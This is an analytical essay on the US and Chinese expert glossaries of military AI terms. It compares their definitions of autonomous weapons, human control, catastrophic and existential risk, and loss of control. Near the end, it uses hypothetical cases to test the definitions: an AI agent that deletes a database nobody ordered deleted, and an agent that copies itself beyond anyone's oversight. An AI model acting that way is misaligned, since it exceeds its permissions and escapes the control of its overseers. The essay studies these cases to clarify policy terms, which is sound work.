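Giles and Hagestad (2013), in *Divided by a common language*, warned that Western engagement with Russia and China on cybersecurity would be extremely difficult without agreed definitions. The agreements of 2013 and 2021 suggest that governments can sometimes take at least modest steps together without such definitions. A ban on certain attacks would be harder to write without them, because each side would need to know which acts it covered.

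In *Lost in Translation* (2011), Yulia Nikitina, a scholar in Moscow, took nearly the opposite view, arguing that Russia and the West destroy trust by treating differences in terminology as signs of irreconcilable values. A summary by PONARS Eurasia, the network that published the memo, adds that misunderstood concepts and missing equivalents are not the cause. This claim is too sweeping for *wēishè*, where a misleading equivalent did cause trouble, but it describes the argument over information security well.

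Clarification has narrowed the dispute over deterrence more than the other two. Cheng, Blasko and Rice disagree about how far Chinese practice differs from American practice, but all three accept that *wēishè* includes compelling an adversary as well as deterring it. An American reader can now ask which function a Chinese writer means. This progress has been among analysts and has not settled anything about Taiwan or the South China Sea.

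Information security is the clearest case of a dispute that clarification exposed but did not resolve. In its 2013 submission to the UN, Britain said it accepted the term when businesses used it to mean cybersecurity, but not when governments used it to treat information itself as a threat. British officials understood this broader meaning and rejected it because governments might use it to justify new limits on free expression.

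The US National Academies and their Chinese partners from the 2008 project are preparing an English–Chinese glossary of cybersecurity and cyber operations. If they only pair the Chinese and English terms for information security, they will hide the two countries' disagreement over what the term means. Negotiators could at least learn of the disagreement from a note on each country's usage, like the ones the 2008 teams wrote for "active defence".

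## The first US and Chinese AI glossaries, 2019–2024

American and Chinese experts on military AI had been talking for almost four years before they began to compare definitions. On 30 August 2024 they published two glossaries, one from each side, with nearly the same 26 headings but mostly different definitions.

### How the talks began

Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS held their first dialogue on AI and national security in Beijing in October 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, recalled in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that people in both capitals were already talking about an AI arms race, while the two governments had very little contact on the subject. Xiao Qian of CISS remembered Brookings raising the idea of a dialogue at a conference in Beijing that July.

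Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, helped lead the first three meetings. The participants kept the meetings confidential until Fu and Allen (2020) described them in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. The two teams had discussed whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, how much human oversight such weapons need, and whether to restrict the data used to train them.

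Definitions were already a problem. The Chinese experts proposed grading weapons on five levels to make clear what role people would have at each: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. But Fu's essay did not define the levels, and the names alone do not show how a partially automated weapon differs from a semi-automated one.

The teams also tried to be precise in other ways. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought the memos were especially valuable because a country that believes its rival doesn't know the dangers has a reason to cut corners on safety. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote crisis scenarios in which nobody could tell whether an accident was American or Chinese.

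By 2023 the teams had met seven times. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined that year, said everyone agreed on the need to manage risks but "kept running into a basic question", namely which risks they meant.

### From a joint glossary to two parallel ones

The two sides set up a terminology working group at the seventh round. It first met by video on 10 August 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the First Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). At the second meeting, on 19 September, the experts discussed 25 terms that appeared on both sides' lists. They still planned to publish a "joint glossary" at that point, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). Xiao later said the P5 glossary had encouraged them, because if five nuclear powers could agree on such sensitive terms after ten years of difficult discussion,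 China and the United States might do the same.

The teams had changed their approach by February 2024, when they met in Munich to discuss the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". Brookings explained that they preferred to compare definitions that each country's government agencies had already published, rather than settle for the "lowest common denominator" of a shared definition.

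The Chinese accounts from the same spring suggest more agreement. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) reported that the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and that 25 had reached "joint interpretation". Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, wrote of "consensus on 25 terms". The published definitions differ too much for the two sides to have agreed on wording, so they more likely agreed on which terms to define. If the 25 were the terms both sides had proposed, they started with 81 different terms and set aside more than two-thirds.

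A joint text would have had practical drawbacks too. An American scholar has no authority to rewrite a Pentagon directive, even to reach a compromise with a Chinese colleague. Agreeing on every definition would have taken longer. The experts published about a year after the working group first met, while the P5 needed more than three years for their first edition.

The list of headings may have come largely from the Chinese side. Under "chain of decision", both glossaries list the same six steps in the same order, from target identification to "task reset". The Chinese experts defined all six, while the Americans defined four terms from their own targeting doctrine, such as "positive identification", and did not define ending or resetting a task.

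### The authors and their sources

CISS named 14 authors. Two worked at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, and two more were retired senior colonels. The American glossary, as published by Brookings (2024), credits only "the U.S. experts involved" in the dialogue. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, headed the American delegation at the time, but readers cannot tell who wrote which entry.

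The Americans took most of their definitions from government documents, including the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, its Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and the 2021 report of a national commission on AI. The Chinese experts used a volume of military terms that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued in 2011, a military encyclopaedia, a national standard on AI terminology, and a working paper that China submitted to the UN.

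Both sides wrote their own definitions when they found no suitable official text. For example, the Americans wrote one for "lethal weapons", and the Chinese experts compiled one for "intelligent weapons" from the views of Chinese scholars over the past 20 years. Schneider observed that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for similar documents from China. This may be why the Chinese experts relied so much on dictionaries.

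### Artificial intelligence, autonomy and intelligence

The American glossary defines artificial intelligence as the ability of machines to perform tasks "that normally require human intelligence", a wording that comes from Pentagon strategy papers. Tsinghua CISS quotes a 2018 Chinese white paper on standards, which defines AI as the theories, methods, technologies and applications that use digital computers to simulate and extend human intelligence, acquire knowledge and use that knowledge to obtain the best results.

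Suppose the two countries promised not to supply "AI" to a third country at war. Under the Chinese definition, the promise could cover a research paper on a new training method, because theories and methods count as AI. The American definition would limit the promise to machines that can perform tasks that "normally" require human intelligence. The word "normally" is a different weakness. Once machines routinely read handwriting or recognise faces, these tasks arguably no longer require human intelligence, so the definition covers less as the technology improves.

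The two sides define autonomy much more similarly. Both distinguish it from automation, in which a machine follows a narrow or fixed routine, and both describe an autonomous system as one that pursues a goal in surroundings that have not been fully specified for it. The remaining difference is that the American entry allows "minimal supervision" by people, while the Chinese definition of autonomous control requires that no human intervene.

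Xiao and Zhu reported that the teams still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. The published entries show the difficulty, since both explain intelligence in terms of autonomy. Instead of defining an intelligent weapon, the Americans quoted a definition of intelligence in unmanned systems that amounts to the ability to act autonomously in a given setting. The Chinese entry defines an intelligent weapon as one to which AI, sensors and automation give some autonomy in making decisions and in finding and attacking targets.

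The distinction between autonomous and intelligent weapons matters for older systems. Since about 1980, American warships have carried a radar-guided gun that can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without an order, following rules that engineers wrote in advance. The gun is autonomous under the American entry because it selects and engages its own targets. Neither glossary specifies whether fixed rules count as AI, so it is unclear whether the gun is also intelligent. It might therefore fall outside a treaty on intelligent weapons, though a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably cover it.

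### A munition that can be recalled

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

The Chinese experts did not define autonomous weapons as a whole. Their entry quotes China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which asks states to divide such weapons into an unacceptable class, to be prohibited, and an acceptable class, to be regulated. Another entry lists five characteristics of the unacceptable class:

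- lethality, meaning a payload and means sufficient to kill
- full autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire mission
- "irreversibility", meaning that nobody can terminate the weapon once it is active
- indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and extends its functions beyond what humans predicted.

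A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose one carries an explosive warhead and searches only for a certain type of air-defence radar. It selects a radar and dives on it without human approval, but an operator watches over a radio link and can call it back until impact. Its software does not change after launch.

This is an autonomous weapon under the American entry. The recall makes no difference, because the entry expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

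Under the Chinese entry, the munition clearly has only the first characteristic, lethality. The operator keeps control throughout the mission and can stop the attack. The munition responds to only one type of radar and does not learn. If the operator never touches the controls, someone might argue that it flew without human intervention, but the entry also mentions control, which the operator still has.

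The munition therefore seems to belong in China's acceptable class. Weapons in that class may be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control, allow human intervention at any time and comply with the laws of war. If an enemy jams the radio link in mid-flight, the munition fits neither class. It is no longer acceptable because the operator cannot intervene, and it is not in the unacceptable class because it still attacks only radars and does not learn.

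### If all five characteristics are required

The Chinese experts wrote that unacceptable weapons "should meet, but not be limited to" the five characteristics. This most naturally means that a weapon must have all five. Any one of them cannot be enough, because lethality is on the list and every rifle is lethal. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, which describes a 2018 version of the list, also treats the five as essential features and calls the definition "somewhat narrow".

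| Version of the munition | Autonomous weapon in the US entry? | Chinese characteristics it has | Unacceptable if all five are required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts one type of radar and can be recalled | Yes | 1 | No |
| As above, but with no radio link | Yes | 3 | No |
| As above, but attacks anything it finds | Yes | 4 | No |
| As above, and learns in unpredictable ways | Yes | 5 | Yes |

The third munition flies beyond anyone's control and kills whatever it finds, but the prohibition does not cover it because its software is fixed. The prohibition also does not cover an ordinary buried landmine, which arguably has every characteristic on the list except learning. A manufacturer could also take a weapon out of the unacceptable class by removing any one characteristic, for example by adding an off switch.

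Armies would lose very little from a ban on the fourth munition. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop or predict, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

In its working paper, China justifies keeping the class small by arguing that general prohibitions could damage countries' legitimate defence and their right to peaceful uses of the technology. It adds that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern if it plays no part in killing, as in a reconnaissance drone. The American definition also excludes such drones, because they do not engage targets.

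The words "not be limited to" may mean that a weapon needs further characteristics, which would make the class of unacceptable weapons even smaller, or that China may later declare other kinds of weapon unacceptable. The second munition has too few characteristics to be unacceptable, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can intervene after launch. The working paper would therefore neither ban it nor, strictly speaking, regulate it.

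The American definition is broader, but that does not make the United States stricter, because the definition does not ban anything. Qi Haotian, who co-wrote the Chinese glossary, explains in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues that the Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Americans were defining what might need a review, while the Chinese experts were defining what states should prohibit. An American and a Chinese diplomat could therefore both truthfully support "controls on autonomous weapons" while one had the first munition in mind and the other only the fourth.

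The American definition may soon change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. American usage is also unsettled. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

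### Human control and controllability

The Chinese experts called "meaningful human control" a scholars' concept, not an official military term. It is not an official term in the United States either. The American glossary's entry comes from a primer by two scholars, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The Pentagon uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the American glossary quotes under "human judgment".

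The closest Chinese counterpart to that phrase is "controllability", which the Chinese experts also call "human control". It means that people can direct, supervise, evaluate, intervene in, suspend or terminate what an AI system does, and that a human always has final responsibility. The Americans had no entry for controllability in 2024 but added one in March 2025.

A commander can exercise judgment before launching a weapon, but the power to suspend or terminate it is useful only after launch. Suppose a commander studies an area carefully, establishes that no civilians are nearby, and launches a munition that has no radio link. The commander may well have exercised an appropriate level of judgment, but the munition fails the Chinese test of controllability because nobody can stop it after launch.

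The Chinese glossary sets a stricter standard for controllability than the American one, even though China would prohibit far fewer weapons. The standard may also be stricter than Chinese practice. In the 1990s China bought the Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars on its own, and the original model had no link that let an operator call it off. The experts may have meant controllability as an ideal for AI in general, since they placed it under "trustworthy AI" and not with the weapons terms.

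### Transparency

Both glossaries define transparency under "trustworthy AI". The Americans describe it as the extent to which information about an AI system is available to the people who deal with it, from its training data to how and when someone decided to deploy it. The Chinese experts say it means that humans can clearly understand, explain and trust how the system makes decisions, uses data and behaves. They add that transparency must not harm national interests or those of the parties involved.

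If a government refused to disclose how its military trained a target-recognition system, the system would not be very transparent in the American sense, whatever the reason for the refusal. In the Chinese sense, the government could argue that it had respected transparency, because disclosure would have harmed the national interest.

The practical difference is probably small, since the Pentagon keeps secrets too, but it would affect how an agreement is drafted. If the two countries promised to be transparent about military AI, American negotiators would want to write a national security exception into the text, while Chinese negotiators could say that the word "transparent" already included one.

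### Chain of command and decision point

For two American military terms, the Chinese experts offered only the nearest equivalent. One was "chain of command", which in American usage means a succession of commanding officers, from superior to subordinate. The Chinese experts paired it with *zhǐhuī guānxì* (指挥关系), "command relationship", described as a continuous line of authority from the top of the command structure down to the basic combat unit. They added that such relationships may change when an operation requires it or forces are reorganised.

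An interpreter who translated *zhǐhuī guānxì* literally could cause confusion, because "command relationships" is a separate term in American doctrine for the various kinds of authority that one commander may have over another's forces. The Chinese entry also omits the fact that political commissars and Communist Party committees share authority with commanders in the PLA. An American officer would want to know this in a crisis, because the authority to order a unit to stop may not rest with the commander alone.

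In American planning, a "decision point" is the place and time at which planners expect a key decision, and they can mark it on a map days in advance. The Chinese equivalent, *dìngxià juéxīn* (定下决心, roughly "to settle on a resolve"), refers to the decision itself, which commanders make after receiving a mission, understanding their superiors' intent and judging the situation.

If the two militaries agreed that a human must be present at every decision point, American planners could produce a list of times and places. Their Chinese counterparts might instead list each occasion when a commander commits troops to action. The lists would overlap, but an unexpected order during a battle might appear only on the Chinese one.

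### The Chinese glossary in two languages

CISS published its glossary in Chinese and English. Most American readers will use the English version, which differs from the Chinese in several places.

| Entry | English version | Chinese version, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable weapons, third characteristic | Irreversibility | Impossibility of termination |
| Acceptable weapons | Humans can intervene at any time | Humans can halt the weapon at any time |
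| Meaningful human control | Humans confirm at critical points | "Purposeful" human control, in which humans give the final confirmation at critical points |
| Chain of command | The "most similar" Chinese term is command relationship | In Chinese, people call it command relationship |
| Trustworthy AI | Ensuring "social security" | Ensuring the safety, or security, of society |
| Artificial intelligence | One definition | Two definitions |

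The English term "irreversibility" could mislead a negotiator, because an irreversible weapon sounds like one whose damage nobody can undo, which would describe almost any bomb. The glossary's entry on non-lethal weapons makes this misreading more likely by using "reversibility" for effects that wear off. The Chinese term, *wúfǎ zhōngzhǐ xìng* (无法终止性), refers only to whether anyone can stop the weapon. The English explanation beside the word gives the right meaning, but a diplomat who quotes only the five headings will leave it out.

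The entry on acceptable weapons is stricter in Chinese. A munition that its operator can redirect to a different radar but cannot stop would satisfy the English version, because the operator can intervene, but not the Chinese one.

The English version looks inconsistent because it omits the word "final". Under "chain of decision", the AI system itself verifies a target and confirms that attacking it is lawful, but under "meaningful human control", humans confirm the target. The Chinese entries are consistent because the machine checks first and a human then gives the final confirmation.

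The term "social security" also involves *ānquán*, which means both safety and security. The Chinese phrase *shèhuì ānquán* (社会安全) refers to protecting society from harm, but an American reading the English term is more likely to think of pensions.

The English version also omits many of the notes on sources. In the Chinese text, Tsinghua CISS lists the Foreign Ministry's position papers of 2021 and 2022 among the references for controllability, and the 2022 paper again for transparency. Readers of the English version cannot tell that these entries draw on official policy, and may take them for the opinions of a few professors. This defeats part of the purpose of the exercise, which was to show each side what the other's government had published.

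None of these differences looks deliberate. They resemble the slips in the 2008 and P5 glossaries, but they are less excusable here because a single team was responsible for both versions.

### What the participants gained

Dong valued the exercise for showing where the two sides saw risks differently. She said the discussion of meaningful human control was partly about reaching a definition, but it also showed how each country's technological traditions and ideas about security shaped its understanding of AI. She thought terminology gave the experts a subject they could still discuss as other exchanges became harder.

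Xiao believed the dialogue had achieved its original aims of building understanding and trust among the experts, but conceded that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. At the January 2025 event where Xiao spoke, nobody described a specific misunderstanding that the glossaries had cleared up.

Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the dialogue, made the largest claim. He told the same audience that progress on human control of nuclear weapons, a principle Presidents Biden and Xi had endorsed in November 2024, "came from the publication of a common glossary". This seems very unlikely. The experts had reached their own understanding on nuclear weapons by April 2024, months before the glossaries appeared, and neither glossary has an entry on nuclear weapons or nuclear command. Kahl said only that the experts had come to agree on the principle in their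 discussions and that the presidents had later endorsed it.

The dialogue had some access to governments. Xiao and Zhu wrote that the organisers invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Sun and Liu, who also helped write the Chinese glossary, proposed in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (2024) that official talks could begin with an exchange of views on AI terminology.

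Neither government has adopted the glossaries. The American experts stated that official policy would supersede their definitions, and CISS called its text "interim findings". In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, an American participant who once worked in government, argued that unofficial experts can explore ideas safely because governments keep "total deniability" and can pick up some of the results or walk away. That deniability also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials have ever used a definition from either glossary.

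Without a joint text, the governments also have nothing to adopt together. A negotiator who wanted a common definition of an autonomous weapon would have to start with two entries written to answer different questions, but could at least learn this from the glossaries.

The first glossaries also left out some of the terms that the experts found difficult. The American participants generally took artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in every area, more seriously as a near-term possibility than the Chinese did. Schneider cited confusion over such terms as a reason for having a glossary, but neither side defined artificial general intelligence. Neither side defined a large language model either, although the teams had already discussed the use of large models in battlefield decisions. The 2024 entries cover weapons, basic AI technology, military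 command and the relationship between humans and machines. The experts did not add terms for wider risks, such as loss of control, until 2025.

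## Definitions of AI risk and loss of control, 2025–2026

After compiling glossaries mostly about weapons and command, the Brookings and Tsinghua experts turned to AI risks. At their twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 risk terms, and each side then defined nine of them. Tsinghua CISS said the aim was to better understand AI's potential security risks. "Loss of control" apparently came later. Brookings added a single American term on 20 January 2026, the same day that CISS published a report on loss of control.

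### The nine American terms

| Term | American definition, shortened |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Risk of an event that permanently harms at least 20% of a nation's population, or immediately makes at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable |
| Existential risk | The same, but for the whole world |
| AI controllability | Ability to understand, regulate and manage how a system decides and what it produces |
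| AI governability | Ability to build AI that does its intended job, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch off systems that misbehave |
| Intentional escalation | An increase in military activity that crosses a line some participant considers significant, as a state intended |
| Unintentional escalation | The same, when the state did not intend or foresee crossing the line |
| Out of control AI-powered military crisis | A chain reaction from a military AI that governments cannot quickly stop, or use of military AI when governments cannot tell what will escalate or what is deliberate |
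| Strategic stability | A temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use force against the other |
| Dual-use technology | Goods or technologies with both civil and military uses |

Taken literally, the entry on controllability requires people to understand how a system makes decisions. No large AI model meets that standard, because researchers can explain only part of what happens inside a large neural network. The Americans put the ability to switch a system off under governability, a term they took from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, so a model with a reliable off switch and a decision process that nobody understands is governable but not controllable. The Chinese experts had included the ability to suspend and terminate a system in their own 2024 entry on controllability. An American could therefore say that today's models are not controllable and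 a Chinese colleague could say that they are, even if both agreed on every fact about the models.

The two escalation entries, adapted from a RAND Corporation primer, define escalation by what the participants think. Suppose a navigation error takes an American drone over a Chinese base. If China considers this serious, the United States has escalated unintentionally, even if nobody in Washington thinks the flight matters. Scholars often separate accidents like this one from cases where a government acts deliberately but misjudges the effect on the other side. The American entry combines the two, although they need different remedies. Better engineering might prevent the accident, but preventing the misjudgment requires knowing which actions the other side would consider serious.

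A crisis can meet the definition of an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" even if no machine malfunctions. For example, both sides' drones may work as designed while neither government can tell whether the other's last move was deliberate.

The American experts defined strategic stability more broadly than the usual American sense by including any use of military force, but more narrowly by leaving out the incentive to build more weapons. Under this entry, two countries could race to build AI weapons and still have a stable relationship, as long as neither had a reason to attack. The definition also omits sanctions and interference in other countries' affairs, which China and Russia had wanted to include in 2016.

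The entry on dual-use technology lists software and high-end electronics as examples, so almost any AI model or advanced chip would qualify. It does not help settle the dispute between Washington and Beijing over what the United States should refuse to sell.

### Twenty percent of a nation

The American experts took the percentages in their definition of "catastrophic risk" from *How Much Is Enough?*, a book about American defence planning in the 1960s by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had both worked for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. McNamara's planners wanted enough nuclear weapons that, even after a Soviet attack, the United States could kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. They judged that this would deter Moscow, and that further warheads would add little damage.

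The figures therefore began as a measure of how much harm the United States should be able to do to another country, not as an estimate of how much a society can suffer and still recover. The experts in the AI dialogue also changed what the percentages measure, from people killed to people permanently harmed, and from industry to infrastructure or livable environment.

| | Approximate population | 20% of the population |
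|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 390,000 | 78,000 |
| United States | 340 million | 68 million |
| China | 1.4 billion | 280 million |
| World | 8.2 billion | 1.6 billion |

There is a good argument for defining a catastrophe by the share of a population affected instead of a fixed number of victims. A country of any size that loses a fifth of its people may be unable to feed or govern itself. A threshold of a million victims would exclude any disaster confined to Iceland, which has fewer than a million people.

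But the threshold is extremely high for large countries. A pandemic that killed 60 million Americans, about 50 times as many as Covid-19 did, would not meet it. The Soviet Union's losses in the Second World War would also fall short if only deaths are counted, since the roughly 27 million dead were about 14% of the population. The number of people who must be harmed also differs between the two countries in the dialogue. An AI-enabled attack that permanently harmed 100 million people would be catastrophic in the United States but not in China. A disease that killed 19% of the people in every country, almost 1.6 billion in total, would not meet the population test for either a catastrophic or an existential risk.

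The American experts did not specify what kind of permanent harm they meant. Their wording does not clearly exclude the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, in which hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans, more than 40% of the population. The data included Social Security numbers, which people rarely change, so the exposure is arguably permanent. The breach was far less serious than a nuclear war, and the experts surely had worse harms in mind.

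The infrastructure test is much easier to meet because the damage need not last. On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. Trains stopped, and traffic lights, phone networks and card payments failed across both countries. Most of the power was back by the next morning, and few people died. But at least half of each country's infrastructure was arguably unusable for several hours, which is enough for a catastrophe under the American entry. A minimum duration, such as a month, would have excluded the blackout.

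### Existential risk without extinction

The American experts defined existential risk by applying the same percentages to the whole world. Philosophers normally use the term for something much worse. The *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", for example by causing human extinction. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, quotes a somewhat broader definition that also covers disasters that kill many people and leave the survivors without the means to rebuild.

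Both definitions depend on whether humanity can recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason for this criterion in 1984. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction would also prevent the lives of all future generations. He expected most people to hold the opposite view.

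The American entry does not make this distinction. On high estimates, the Black Death killed more than a fifth of the world's population in the 14th century, which would meet the American definition. It was not an existential catastrophe in the philosophers' sense, because the population later grew far larger. A computer attack that shut down half the world's infrastructure for a week would also be existential under the American definition but not the philosophers'. A permanent world dictatorship that killed few people and kept the power stations running could be existential in the philosophers' sense, by destroying humanity's potential, without clearly meeting either American test.

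Even when everyone is speaking English, an American delegate who warns of existential risk might mean a disaster that most of humanity would survive, while many AI researchers listening would think the delegate meant extinction.

Chinese official language is in some ways closer to the philosophers' usage. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as non-binding but a possible preview of future standards. The framework calls for preventing uncontrolled risks that threaten humanity's "survival and development". China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described humanity's long-term survival as one of the framework's aims. The newsletter AI Safety in China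 found nearly the same phrase in a report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the Cyberspace Administration. "Development" is vague, though, and could cover a long recession as well as the loss of humanity's future.

### Two definitions of loss of control

The experts met in Dubai in November 2025 and used specific scenarios to discuss loss of control, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). The definitions followed two months later.

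The American definition of loss of control is a single sentence without a source. It describes "a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The causes given are misalignment, meaning the system pursues goals its makers did not want, and a capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication.

The Chinese definition fills a bilingual report, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Its author, Li Qiang, directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. Li found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI, and started from the ordinary meaning of *shīkòng* (失控), which people generally understand as the opposite of control. Li then defined it as either of two situations:

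- an AI system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives"
- humans cannot exercise effective oversight and intervention over its operation.

The second situation resembles the American definition, but the first does not, because it concerns whether the system works as intended rather than whether anyone can correct it. A system can fail to do what people want while they can still switch it off.

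Even the similar parts of the two definitions differ in logic. In the American text, people who are "unable to direct or oversee" a system can normally do neither, while people who cannot exercise oversight *and* intervention, as in the Chinese text, may lack only one of them. If engineers can watch everything an AI agent does but cannot stop or redirect it, they have lost control under the Chinese text but not under a literal reading of the American text, because they can still oversee the agent. The American experts probably did not intend this, and overseeing something arguably includes the power to intervene. Replacing "or" with "and" in the American text would remove the doubt.

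Li's report also varies between its two languages. In English, loss of control means falling short of a "threshold" of control, while the Chinese refers only to falling short of control. In Chinese, terrorists *will* exploit weapons knowledge in AI if nobody manages it effectively, while in English they "may be able to". The most misleading difference is that developers are advised in Chinese to test regularly whether a model could get out of control, but in English they "will be required" to. An American reader could easily conclude that China planned to make this testing a legal duty, although the passage comes from the non-binding framework.

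Other Chinese bodies do not always translate *shīkòng* as "loss of control". In March 2026 China's defence ministry criticised unrestricted military use of AI by the United States in a statement whose bilingual headline translated the word as "technological runaway". A search of the ministry's English statements for "loss of control" would miss this statement.

### When weapons knowledge gets out of control

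Under the general definition, Li listed two kinds of *shīkòng*. One is behavioural, as when an AI agent deviates from its expected course and causes unpredictable physical consequences. The other is loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. AI models learn some of the underlying science from their training data, and extremists could use them to design or make such weapons.

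In the second kind, knowledge escapes control, even though the AI may be doing exactly what its user asks. English has a similar usage in the nuclear field, where the IAEA describes lost or stolen radioactive material as "out of regulatory control" without implying that the material acts on its own. The Chinese phrase for weapons knowledge makes sense in the same way, but it is confusing in a definition of loss of control over AI.

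Li took the passage on weapons knowledge from Framework 2.0, which also supplied a scenario in which an AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* shows that the first version of the framework put these two dangers in different classes. It listed help with nuclear or biochemical weapons under the risks of applying AI, and a self-aware AI beyond human control under AI's indirect social and environmental effects.

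Chinese experts also distinguish misuse from loss of control in other writing. In March 2026 Tsinghua CISS published a collection on terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors who use AI to do harm. It uses the word *lànyòng* (滥用), "misuse", throughout, including in a chapter by Li. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao lists loss of control among the technical risks of AI and help for terrorists among the risks of its application. Li's wide definition may therefore reflect the framework's wording more than a settled view that misuse is a kind of loss of control.

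### Two tests from the law of state responsibility

Li also offered two legal definitions of control "for reference". International courts developed them to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports.

"Effective control" comes from the case that Nicaragua won against the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that the United States would be responsible for the Contras' abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place, and that its support for the Contras was not enough.

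The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered this test too strict for organised groups. In the 1999 Tadić case, it required only "overall control", meaning that a state helps organise, coordinate or plan a group's military actions as well as funding or equipping it. The state need not have ordered any particular act. In 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected this looser test for state responsibility and kept its own.

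Li's version of effective control is stricter than the court's because it requires proof that the state directly ordered the acts in question. The court would also accept proof that the state had effective control of the operation.

Li suggested that both tests could apply by analogy, with an AI system in place of the armed group. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to make a program run faster, and the agent deletes a database that was slowing it down. The company pays for the agent, equips it and plans its work, so it has overall control. But nobody ordered the deletion, so the company lacks effective control in Li's sense. If loss of control is the absence of control, the agent is out of control under the effective control test but not under the overall control test. The effective control test, which is stricter, would also put most agents out of control most of the time, since people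 use them to avoid ordering every step.

The legal tests also concern past acts, because courts use them to decide who is responsible, whereas a safety engineer wants to know whether anyone can still stop an act in progress. A munition that has lost its radio link is still under effective control in Li's sense if a commander ordered the attack, even though nobody can call it back.

Both legal tests also create a problem of incentives, because a state escapes responsibility by showing that it lacked control. If governments could make the same argument about their AI systems, they might use a loss of control to excuse an attack. Existing law mostly rules this out, since a state is responsible for its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. Li did not choose between the two tests or explain how either would fit with the main definition. The tests seem more useful for deciding who should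 pay for damage than for deciding whether people have lost control of a machine.

### Three cases

The two definitions agree about the most alarming kind of case and disagree about some much more common ones.

| Case | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives wrong answers, but its owner can switch it off | Not a loss of control | Loss of control, because the system does not work as intended |
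| An agent copies itself to other computers, where nobody can monitor or stop it | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| An extremist uses an obedient model to help make a weapon | Probably not a loss of control | Loss of control over weapons knowledge |

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, though the airline's rules did not allow this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him. The airline could have corrected the chatbot or switched it off at any time, so it had not lost control under the American definition. It had under the Chinese definition, unless "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" is read as excluding single mistakes. Li wrote that loss of control typically appears as abnormal behaviour, which does not clearly exclude single mistakes.

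Under the American definition, engineers lose control of the self-copying agent only when some copies are beyond their reach. If they can find and delete every copy, they can still direct the system. Under the Chinese definition, they lose control as soon as the agent makes a copy that nobody wanted. If a military designed a program to spread through enemy networks, the copying would be intended, so the Chinese definition would apply only if the operators could no longer monitor the program and intervene.

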